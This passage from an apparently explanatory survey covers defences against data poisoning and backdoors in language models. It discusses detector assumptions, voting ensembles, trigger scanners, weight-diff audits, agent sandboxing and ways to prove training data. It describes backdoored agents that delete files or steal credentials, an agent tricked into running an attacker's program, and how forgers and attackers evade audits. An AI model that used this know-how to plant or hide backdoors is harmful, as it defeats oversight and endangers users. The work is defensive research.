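The same problem exists with text. Suppose cooks in some region really do add cinnamon to anything they make in a copper saucepan. Their recipes could be identical to the prankster's, and a model would learn the same habit from either. The recipes would differ only in the writers' intentions, which the text doesn't contain.

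Every detector therefore relies on some assumption about the attack or the clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues find four kinds in earlier work, mostly on images:

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model | An attacker who knows the defence can make them overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the picture | The attacker uses something else, such as a hat |
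| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The attacker uses examples with correct labels |
| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Models also need features that occur in only a few examples |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they imagine training many models on random parts of the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the models' average performance on examples with a certain feature when exactly *k* such examples were in the training set. The feature's strength is then

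*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

so a strong feature is one where a single extra example makes a large difference. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed much more than another picture with grass helps with grass. To illustrate the definition, the team put a red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and gave them all the same label. They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their practical detector uses a cheaper approximation and worked against a range of standard attacks.

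They defend the assumption by arguing that if some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, an attacker could use it as a better backdoor. This argument is reasonable for an image classifier but less reassuring for an agent that can run commands. A backdoor that steals credentials half the time is dangerous even if the dataset has many stronger features, and removing those features would mostly destroy useful data.

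Searching can still be useful despite this result. A developer may have good reasons to think that an attacker will use an odd phrase or that a recipe file shouldn't contain shell commands. But a detector's score applies only to attacks that fit its assumptions, and an attacker who can read about the detector will try to find an attack that doesn't fit them.

### Voting among 500 models

Levine and Feizi took a different approach, which limits the damage without finding the poison. Their method, partition voting, works with any classifier, such as a spam filter:

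1. A hash of each record's content assigns it to one part of the dataset.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. For every new input, the models vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Each poisoned record goes into one part and can change at most one model's vote. If that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two votes. If ties go to the original winner, the result therefore stays the same as long as the number of added or removed records is at most half the original gap.

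Suppose 11 models classify an email and vote 8 to 3 for "spam". Two poisoned records can't change the result, because at worst they make the vote 6 to 5. Three might reverse it to 5 to 6. This limit holds for every kind of poison, including text that no auditor would recognise as poisoned.

Protection against 250 poisoned records requires a gap of 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 500 models even if they all agree. With 500 models, each trains on 0.2% of the data. If only 90% of the models agree and the rest all choose the same wrong answer, the developer needs 625 models, each trained on 0.16% of the data.

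A 0.2% share of FineWeb's original 15 trillion tokens is 30 billion tokens, about right for a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Training 500 such models would take far less compute than training one large model on the whole dataset. But each model would be weak, and combining their outputs by voting would not match the performance of a strong model.

Voting suppresses rare knowledge along with rare poison. If only 50 documents mention a fact, at most 50 of the 500 models were trained on it, and the rest can outvote them. Khaddaj and colleagues make the same point about images and note that Levine and Feizi could guarantee safety against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping good accuracy. For a chatbot, the models would also have to vote on every token, and the guarantee would apply to one token at a time.

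A weaker version might still be useful. If a developer splits a dataset into ten parts, each model trains on a tenth of the data instead of 0.2%, and 250 poisoned documents spread at random put about 25 in each part. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 failed to plant the gibberish backdoor at any model size. An attacker would need at least 1,500 poisoned documents to get 250 into each of six models, which is a majority. However, no theorem guarantees that 25 documents are harmless, and nobody seems to have tested this approach with large language models.

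### What public audits have found

Audits of open datasets have found serious problems other than poisoning. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the dataset offline. The investigators could check images against the hashes that child-protection organisations keep of known illegal images. In 2025, an audit led by Rachel Hong of the University of Washington examined only about 0.1% of CommonPool and found real people's passports, credit cards and CVs.

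Auditing 0.1% of CommonPool was enough to find personal documents because the dataset contains many of them. If it contained 250 poisoned images, a random sample of the same size would have only a 22% chance of including any. Poisoned images are also harder to recognize than passports, because they may look entirely normal. And while even one passport is a privacy problem, a single poisoned image may have no effect on a model.

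Something with a standard form is much easier to search for. Lee and colleagues looked for signs that owners objected to the use of their images by searching the captions, the text visible in the images and the metadata for copyright notices. In the English part of a 128-million-image subset, they found 1.22 million images with notices, which suggests about 122 million in the full dataset. Almost 90% of the 1.22 million had the notice in a metadata field made for that purpose. The three searches mostly found different images, so checking only the captions would have missed over 90%.

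Watermarks were harder to detect. The team looked through 955 random images and found watermarks on 106, from which they estimate that 9% to 13% of the dataset has one. They then tried an automatic detector that was 96.7% accurate on a standard test in which half of the images had watermarks. On the CommonPool sample, it found only 52% of the watermarked images, and 57% of the images it flagged had no watermark. The lower share of watermarked images explains part of the drop, but the detector also made more mistakes because it often mistook other text for a watermark.

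Poison detectors could have the same problem in practice. Most researchers test them on small datasets where a large share of the data is poisoned (a tenth in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*), but a pretraining dataset may have one poisoned document in four million. Unlike a watermark, which is meant to be seen, a poisoned document can also be rewritten by an attacker until the detector misses it.

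No public audit seems to have found a working backdoor in a widely used open dataset, but this is weak evidence that there are none. LAION-5B had been public for 21 months before anyone reported illegal images in it, even though investigators already had lists of hashes to check against.

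## Testing and restricting a model trained on uncertain data

A developer who can't rule out poisoned data in a dataset can train on it anyway and examine the finished model. This model audit tests the combined effect of all the data, including records that look harmless individually. But to find planted behaviour, the auditor has to trigger it or recognise its traces inside the model.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

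The recipe assistant recommends cinnamon whenever a question mentions a copper saucepan. If one question in 100,000 mentions such a pan, a test with 10,000 random questions has less than a 10% chance of including one that does. An attacker can also pick a trigger that no tester would think of typing.

Benchmark scores don't help much in detecting backdoors either. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained matching clean models without the poisoned examples. Their companion post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, reports that scores on three standard tests of reasoning and common sense hardly differed between the two groups. On a fourth test, TruthfulQA, the backdoored models scored from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than their clean counterparts, but only someone who has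 the clean model to compare against can notice such a difference.

Many of the backdoored models had also become easier to jailbreak. All sorts of odd strings, not just the planted trigger, made them comply with harmful requests. This is a useful warning sign, but Hughes and colleagues think backdoors this crude would never get into a production model, so a developer shouldn't expect a competent attacker to leave the same sign.

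### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who knows which behaviour to look for can try many inputs and see which ones produce it. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger usually ranked near the top, but in one 4-billion-parameter model it ranked in the middle, among many other tokens that also produced the behaviour.

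The researchers had made sure that the trigger was among the candidates. Without that help, testing every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 on 150 prompts requires the model to generate 15 million answers. If the trigger is two tokens long, there are 10 billion pairs to test, which requires 1.5 trillion answers.

A program can use the model's gradients to construct an input that produces the behaviour, instead of trying every possible input. The gradient methods in *ToxScreen* never recovered a planted trigger, because they found general jailbreaks instead. A more elaborate method, which measures how strongly a token disrupts the weights responsible for refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

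Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner that gets its candidates from the model itself. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. Find the strings that recur most in this output.
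3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions. Keep the ten pieces that best fit three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
4. Check whether any of the ten strongly changes the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time. The scanner also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For these backdoors, the scanner's last step counted security flaws in the code, so the auditor needed some idea of the behaviour to look for.

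Triggers are often imprecise, which helps auditors. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so an auditor may not need to recover the whole phrase. An attacker could make the trigger more exact with extra training. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly tested fixed phrases that the models had learned in fine-tuning. A model may reproduce a planted web page less readily if it saw the page once among billions.

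Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a topic or the date, are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and tried to find the situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Examining weights and internal activity

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, compared reconstructing a backdoor's trigger with analysing the model's weights directly. Research teams built detectors for image classifiers, language models and other systems, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as fast and best suited to small models for which the auditor has reference models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor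 become too faint to detect statistically. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

Detectors that worked on images often failed on text. The teams also found "natural trojans", accidental backdoors like the one that ImageNet's tennis balls create. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness but not an attack.

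Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This is fair for triggers based on meaning, but seems too sweeping for simple backdoors. Less than two weeks later, the Microsoft scanner had success with fixed trigger phrases in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

If the auditor has the original model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from, they can limit the examination to what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on backdoored copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their best method subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the directions in which the weights changed most, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. For the recipe assistant, "cinnamon" should appear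 near the top. A word that named the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of 12 tests. Scoring those tests required knowing the right word, whereas a real auditor has to read the lists and guess.

An attacker can evade these comparisons in two ways, and none of the methods withstood both. Methods that compare the two models' internal activity or output on ordinary text fail if the attacker trains the model to stay close to the original whenever the trigger is absent. Methods that compare weights withstand this, but fail if the attacker reorders the model's hidden units, which can be done without changing its behaviour.

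Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model, so it had detected that the model learned to recognize the trigger, not that it had a backdoor. Without these controls, two of their results would have looked like detections. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with its original can therefore lead to false detections.

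Auditors can also compare individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

An auditor without the original model can still look for unusual weights. Zeng, Severi and colleagues report in *Lazare, veni foras* that detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of edited models and 9.7% of clean ones. These figures are for models that researchers edited by hand, not models trained on poisoned data. Whether the rates are good enough depends on how rare backdoors are. If a hosting site scanned 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would catch about nine but also flag about 970 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The same detector is much more useful to a company that is choosing between three models and can tolerate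 wrongly rejecting one.

### Questioning the model

The simplest audit is to ask the model. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models trained with Phantom Transfer, the attack that hides a preference in thousands of harmless-looking answers. They asked each model about its favourite thing, its loyalties, and what it should remember to mention or leave out. For the open-weights models, they also wrote the opening words of an answer on these subjects and let the model continue. GPT-5 then judged whether something was off. Half of the experiments used the ordinary version of the attack and half the version with a trigger, which none of the questions contained:

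| Model | No trigger: questions | No trigger: prepared openings | Trigger: questions | Trigger: prepared openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma 3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Direct questions exposed every model with the ordinary version, but with a 30% false-alarm rate. The judge rarely worked out what was wrong, mentioning the target of the preference in at most 40% of cases and never for two of the four models. With the trigger version, most results were close to those for the clean model. Gemma 3 was an exception at 80%, which the study doesn't explain. The judge never mentioned the trigger or the target in this version.

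The team also used Petri, a tool in which one language model interrogates another over many turns and a third scores the transcript. On a scale of 0 to 10 for "needs attention", the models with the ordinary version scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean model scored 6.4. Petri's standard instructions tell the interrogator that the model has a secret or a quirk, which may be why the clean model looked suspicious. When Draganov and colleagues instructed the interrogator to look for backdoors instead, the clean model scored 4.8 for having one, which was higher than the scores of two of the four models that did.

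### Trying to switch off an unknown backdoor

A developer might skip detection and try to disable whatever backdoor a model has. One method is activation steering. While the model runs, its activity in a given layer is a long list of numbers, *h*, and steering replaces it with

*h* + *αv*

where *v* is a direction linked to some behaviour and *α* sets the strength of the push. To find *v*, researchers typically record the activity in two contrasting situations and take the difference.

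Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned with "abliterated" models, which are modified to remove their tendency to refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 of these, mostly from individual uploaders. Comparing their hashes with the original model's can't reveal a backdoor, because abliteration changes the weights anyway.

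The team first tried steering along a direction built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. This worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. So a direction that reveals a backdoor's activity does not necessarily control it. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who knows the trigger can simply block it in the input.

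The study also warns that multiple-choice benchmarks used to test such a repair can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

### Trial runs

Before a large training run, a developer can fine-tune a small model on the intended mixture of data and look for strange behaviour. Poison may appear only when datasets are combined, so the trial has to include all of them. Using a random tenth of the data to save money is a mistake, because it also removes nine tenths of the poison. A trial with 25 poisoned documents may look fine when the full run, with 250, goes wrong.

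It is safer to keep all of the doubtful data and take a sample of the rest. The formula from Clarke and colleagues' number-list experiment, with the same illustrative constants, shows the difference:

| Training data | Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Predicted strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| A tenth of everything | 500 | 10,000 | 24% |
| All doubtful data, a tenth of the rest | 5,000 | 10,000 | 69% |

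The last option also suits testing for attacks such as Phantom Transfer, which depend on the poisoned share of the data, because it raises that share from about 5% to 33%. The trial may then exaggerate a problem that would hardly show in the full run, but that is better than missing a serious one.

The developer should then train a second model without the doubtful source and compare the two. If the first recommends cinnamon in 36 of 400 fish dishes and the second in 12, random variation in the answers alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But training runs also vary by chance, so the developer needs several runs of each kind. Genuine recipes for spiced fish in the doubtful file could also explain the gap, so it's better to replace the file with trusted recipes of the same sort than to leave it out. The replacement serves the same purpose as the controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained.

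The uneven results of Phantom Transfer suggest that a small model may respond differently from the final one, so the trial model should come from the same family and be as large as the budget allows. A comparison will not reveal a backdoor if the test questions don't include its trigger.

### Limiting what the model can do

Restricting what a model can do can limit the harm it causes even if every audit fails. A model that only writes text can mislead people, but an agent that runs commands can also delete their files. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, points out that a coding agent normally inherits all the privileges of the developer who starts it, and recommends treating it as untrusted code.

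The commands from the agent backdoors described earlier show which limits matter:

| What the backdoor does | What limits the harm | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes working files | The agent works on a copy | Work since the last saved version is lost |
| Sends away passwords or keys | The agent's machine has none, or only short-lived ones | The agent can send away the code it is working on |
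| Downloads and runs a script | The agent can reach only listed websites | The attacker puts the script on a listed site, such as a code repository |

The limits have to cover every tool. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* describes a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub and could hide secrets from the commands it ran. Its file-reading tool had no such protection and could be used to read the project's API key. The software also has to enforce its advertised limits. According to Trent, researchers disclosed in September 2026 that four major coding agents let users pin a plugin to a reviewed version but never checked that the installed code matched it.

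A person can also approve risky commands before the agent runs them. If an agent issues 300 commands a day and its user has to approve each one, the user will soon approve them without reading. Requiring approval only for commands that install software, delete files or contact a new website may reduce the requests to ten a day, which the user can read properly.

Approval fails when the dangerous command looks routine. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which Claude Code set up a project from a repository with no obvious malicious code. The normal setup steps led it to fetch and run an attacker's program, which gave the attacker control of the machine. The attack worked without a poisoned model, so agents need these limits even if their training data is clean, and guarding against poisoned data adds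 little extra work.

### One dataset, three uses

How much testing a dataset deserves depends on what the model will do. Imagine a public file of 50,000 questions and answers, some about cooking and some about computers, from an author nobody knows. A student, a shop and a software company each want to fine-tune a model on it. Assume, purely for illustration, that the chance of a harmful backdoor is one in 1,000, and that a $2,000 audit would find it half the time:

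| Use | Loss if the backdoor works | Expected loss | Expected saving from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experiment | $5,000 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Customer chatbot | $500,000 | $500 | $250 |
| Agent with shell access | $20 million | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The student wants to know whether training on shorter answers makes a model worse at maths. A trigger that never appears in the maths questions can't affect the result, though other poisoned data might. The student should record the file's hash so others can repeat the work, and train a comparison model on different data to see whether the result depends on this file. The model can run on a machine without passwords or private data. If the student later publishes the weights, someone may build an agent with them, so the student should name the dataset in the model's description and note that its author is unknown.

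The shop sells kitchenware and wants a chatbot to answer customers. Anyone can type anything into it, including someone who knows the trigger. At worst, the chatbot could favour one brand, give abusive answers or repeat its private instructions. The shop can name these behaviours in advance, so it can test for them. It should train models with and without the file, ask both about every brand the shop sells, and read a sample of real conversations after launch. It should also keep secrets out of the instructions and leave refunds to its staff. In the table, the $2,000 audit isn't worth its price for the shop, but a few hundred questions about brands cost much less.

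The software company wants an agent that can run any command on its developers' computers, so an attacker may need to succeed only once. To show with 95% confidence that the agent misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, the company needs about 30,000 test runs without a failure. The result applies only to tasks like those tested. Since a trigger can be the company's own name in a file path or a future date, the company should run the tests in a copy of its real systems and set the clock forward for some of them.

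Such tests can reveal a backdoor but can't justify giving the agent full access. The company can leave the file out, or keep its questions and have a trusted model write new answers, but it should restrict the agent either way. If isolation and approvals reduce the worst loss from $20 million to $100,000, the expected loss falls from $20,000 to $100. That $19,900 reduction is far more than the audit would save.

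## Proving which data a model was trained on

Searching a published dataset for poison helps only if the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else. A dishonest developer can publish a harmless dataset, train on it plus 250 poisoned documents, and release the resulting weights. Ruling this out requires showing that the weights came from the published data alone.

### Why a second training run settles little

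Few people can afford to retrain a large model to check which data it was trained on, and even a faithful second run almost never produces the same weights, because rounding errors differ between runs.

Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split a long sum into thousands of parallel parts, in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Some chips also round once where others round twice, or produce different random numbers from the same seed. Changing the number of GPUs can even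 change the order of the training data. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so small differences accumulate.

Most training software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result every time on the same machine. A user who retrains the model on different hardware may still get different weights. The user therefore has to allow for some difference from the developer's weights, and a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor within that margin.

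### Proof of learning

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, a way to check a training run in pieces, to settle disputes about who owns a model. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and gives them to a verifier, along with the training settings and a list of the data used between each checkpoint and the next. The verifier picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and compares the result with the saved checkpoint.

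Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a later version of the comparison. Let *W*₀ and *W*₁ be the reported weights before and after a segment, and *V* the weights that the verifier gets. The verifier accepts the segment if

‖*V* − *W*₁‖ / ½(‖*V* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖) < *ε*

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights and *ε* is the tolerance. If the reported weights moved by 10 units and the verifier's moved by 10.2 in the same direction, the error is 0.2 ÷ 10.1, or about 2%.

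Checking every segment of a training run takes as much computation as the original training, so a verifier normally checks only a few. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggested that a public trust could provide training data and use proof of learning to check that developers hadn't used any other dataset. A developer might, for instance, train on a private collection first and then on the trust's data.

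Researchers have found several ways to forge the evidence. A trainer can:

- start from supposedly random weights that are already close to the finished model
- construct or reorder training examples so that they push the weights towards a chosen result
- join the beginning of an honest run to the end of another run that used hidden data
- invent checkpoints between the two runs to disguise the jump

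Zingg and colleagues conclude that proof of learning is too fragile to provide enough assurance.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues tried to block these forgeries with a stricter protocol, Proof-of-Training-Data. It should withstand even forgers who can use more computation than the original training did, while proof of learning only has to withstand those who use less.

The trainer hashes every example, joins the hashes with a small number the trainer chooses, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single letter in the dataset gives an unrelated seed. The trainer therefore can't pick convenient starting weights. The trainer also can't design examples to steer the model at a certain point in training, because they don't know the order until the data is final.

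The trainer can still try several seeds by changing the small number. Zingg and colleagues suggest using a public source of random numbers instead. The trainer would first publish a hash of the dataset, and the random numbers would then determine which documents to use and in what order. This might force an attacker to plant more poisoned data, but nobody has measured how much more.

The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly produced it. This test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen. For an example *d* and weights *W*, the memorisation score is

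*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on withheld text − loss on *d*

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss is 3.2 on withheld text and 3.1 on *d*, the score is 0.1. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. The score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment, and then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, and it became clearer as the models grew.

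Invented checkpoints don't show these peaks. If a forger splices together checkpoints from separate runs, memorization of earlier data stops abruptly at the join. Testing 1% of the data was enough to detect such forgeries, and took about 1.3% as much computation as training. The test can also reveal that a trainer skipped some of the data it claims to have used.

Hidden extra data is much harder to detect, because the verifier can't measure how well a model has memorized documents the verifier doesn't have. A large addition leaves other traces. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of code from GitHub to one segment, the weights moved suspiciously far, and retraining the segment exposed the mismatch. But they acknowledge that their protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that it can't yet detect a planted backdoor.

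The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was almost 60 times larger, in tokens, than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a gibberish backdoor. Those documents contain 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of the roughly 490 million in each segment of the GPT-2 run. They would fit into one of the run's 18,000 batches.

The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data doesn't exist in advance. And a trainer might insert a backdoor by making an edit to the weights that is too small for the checks to detect.

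Both protocols require the trainer to show the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, commercial developers are likely to be reluctant to do this. Disclosure should be less of a problem for fully open models, whose developers already publish most of this material.

### Training that anyone can repeat exactly

If an honest rerun gave exactly the same weights, the verifier would need no tolerance and could detect even one extra document. There are two ways to make reruns exact.

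Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024 that the trainer record its rounding decisions. The trainer calculates with more digits than necessary, rounds after each operation, and notes the direction whenever the number was close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. Suppose the trainer gets 100.4999 and the verifier, on a different chip, gets 100.5001. Rounded separately, these become 100 and 101. With the trainer's note, the verifier also rounds down to 100, and the two calculations stay identical. The verifier should follow the notes only in such close cases, because otherwise a dishonest trainer could use them to manipulate the result.

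The other way is to make every chip round alike. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, wrote a library that adds numbers in the same order and rounds them the same way on all supported hardware, from data-centre GPUs to Apple laptops. They used it to train OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The order of the training data depends only on the random seed and the dataset, not on the number of GPUs.

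Gensyn published the dataset, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. It also computed hashes of the data, weights and other training state at each of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can replay a step on one machine, doing the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, and compare the hashes. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and after each restart Gensyn confirmed that the repeated steps gave the same hashes.

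Training this way was about five times slower than with well-optimised ordinary software, and nearly seven times slower with the hashes at every step. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

Auditing also takes a lot of computation. A typical step took the 48 GPUs 28 seconds, or about 22 minutes of work for one GPU, and the whole run would take one GPU about 3.7 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

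The volunteers have to cover every step between them, because most steps process 4.7 million tokens and a dishonest developer could fit all 250 poisoned documents into a single step. Auditors who replay a random tenth of the steps have a 90% chance of missing that step. A user who doesn't replay the whole run has to trust the volunteers' reports, and the volunteers have to trust Gensyn's proprietary library. Zingg and colleagues consider this kind of training too inefficient for the largest models.

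### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The trainer publishes hashes of the data and the weights, along with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. The verifier checks the proof without repeating the training or seeing the data. To cheat, the trainer would have to break the cryptography or exploit a mistake in how the proof describes the training.

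The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reviewed the existing systems in June 2026. The largest models whose full training had been proved had tens of millions of parameters. The largest model in any training proof had 13 billion parameters, but that proof covered only one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on, and took about 250 seconds to produce. At that speed, proving a 1,000-step fine-tuning run would take almost three days. One estimate cited in the paper puts the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times the original computation.

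Existing systems also use exact arithmetic, while GPUs round. They therefore prove a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system that would avoid both problems by requiring the developer to prove only selected steps. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its starting weights and the dataset. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while an independent device records the traffic between the computers. An auditor then picks a step, and the developer must prove that the published data and weights produced the recorded results.

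They estimate that this would slow the training of a model with 405 billion parameters by 2% to 10%, and that a first working version would take about three years. They list 13 open problems, and nobody has built the design yet. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only part of their weights for each token, as many of the largest now do. A check of randomly chosen steps could also miss a few poisoned batches, as with OPEN-1B.

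### Attested training in secure hardware

In attested training, the user relies on a chip to vouch for the run. Zingg and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The developer loads the training code into a protected part of the chip, where the developer can't change it unnoticed.
2. The chip computes a hash of the code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
3. The training code adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces to a signed report.
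4. The user checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of the published code, data and weights.

If the developer feeds in an extra file, that file's hash won't match the published dataset. Users can check this without repeating any training, but they need the code, data and weights, so the public gets the full benefit only with fully open models.

So far, researchers have shown attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of the limits of secure hardware. Zingg and colleagues give no figures for model size or slowdown. They expect the hardware limits to ease, since NVIDIA has built similar protection into its Hopper GPUs.

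Attested training replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer. Someone who obtained a certified key or broke the chip's protection could sign a false report. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make such chips, so governments that want to check each other's AI projects might not accept the chips.

### Testing whether a model has seen a document

An outsider can also test a finished model for signs that its developer trained it on certain documents. These tests, called membership tests, don't require records of the training run. Language models usually predict text better if they were trained on it. But they also predict simple text well, so accurate prediction alone is only weak evidence that a document was in the training data.

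*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) compares each suspect document with similar ones that the developer is known not to have trained on. The method splits each document into pieces and calculates several measures for each piece, such as its perplexity and how well the model predicts the hardest tokens. It combines these measures into one score, using a formula fitted to documents known to be in or out of the training data. It then converts each piece's score to a *p*-value, which is roughly the share of unused pieces that score at least as high.

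Often only a few passages of a long document leave a trace, and a simple average would hide them. The method therefore converts each piece's *p* to cot(π*p*), which is 0 for *p* = 0.5 and about 318 for *p* = 0.001, and averages the results. A paper with seven pieces at *p* = 0.5 and one at 0.001 scores about 40. A plain average of 1 − *p* would give 0.56, barely above the 0.5 for a paper with every piece at *p* = 0.5.

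The auditor then compares the document's score with those of *n* unused documents. If *k* of them score at least as high, the document's *p*-value is

(1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1)

If one of 99 unused documents scores higher than the document being tested, the *p*-value is 0.02. A cut-off of 5% should wrongly flag at most 5% of unused documents. When flagging documents from a large collection, the auditor uses a stricter rule that keeps the expected share of wrongly flagged documents on the list below 10%. To flag ten documents out of 100, for instance, each must have a *p*-value of 0.01 or less.

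Niu and colleagues tested the method on three models whose training data they knew:

| Documents and model | Used documents found with 1% false alarms | With 5% false alarms | Share on the list of suspects when the developer used all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from pretraining, Pythia 6.9B | 15.6% | 23.0% | 11–13% |
| Synthetic web text, ten rounds of fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B | 15.2% | 39.0% | Under a third |
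| Medical questions and answers, two rounds of fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.5% | 82.1% | Over 90% |

It is easier to show that a developer used some part of a collection. When half of the scientific papers came from the training data, a test of the whole collection detected this about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. The test was much weaker when few of the documents came from the training data. When 10% of the synthetic text did, the test detected it in 9% to 26% of trials, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

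These error rates hold only if the comparison documents resemble the suspect ones in everything except their use in training. In a test where the unused medical records included more long answers, false accusations rose above the guaranteed maximum of 10% in collections where only a tenth of the records had been used.

A standard membership test can point to the wrong dataset. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 7,000 real medical conversations and imagined a trainer who claimed to have used only conversations written by ChatGPT. The test supported the false claim because ChatGPT's text is simpler and easier to predict. It did so again when the trainer paraphrased the real conversations or trained a second model on the first one's answers. Huang and colleagues instead compare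 the wording and meaning of the model's output with the suspected source, and report that this method still works in both of those cases.

Membership tests can support a claim that a developer used certain data. Someone could test a sample of a model's published dataset for signs that the model was trained on it. If none of the sample showed such signs, that would be a reason to doubt the developer's claim.

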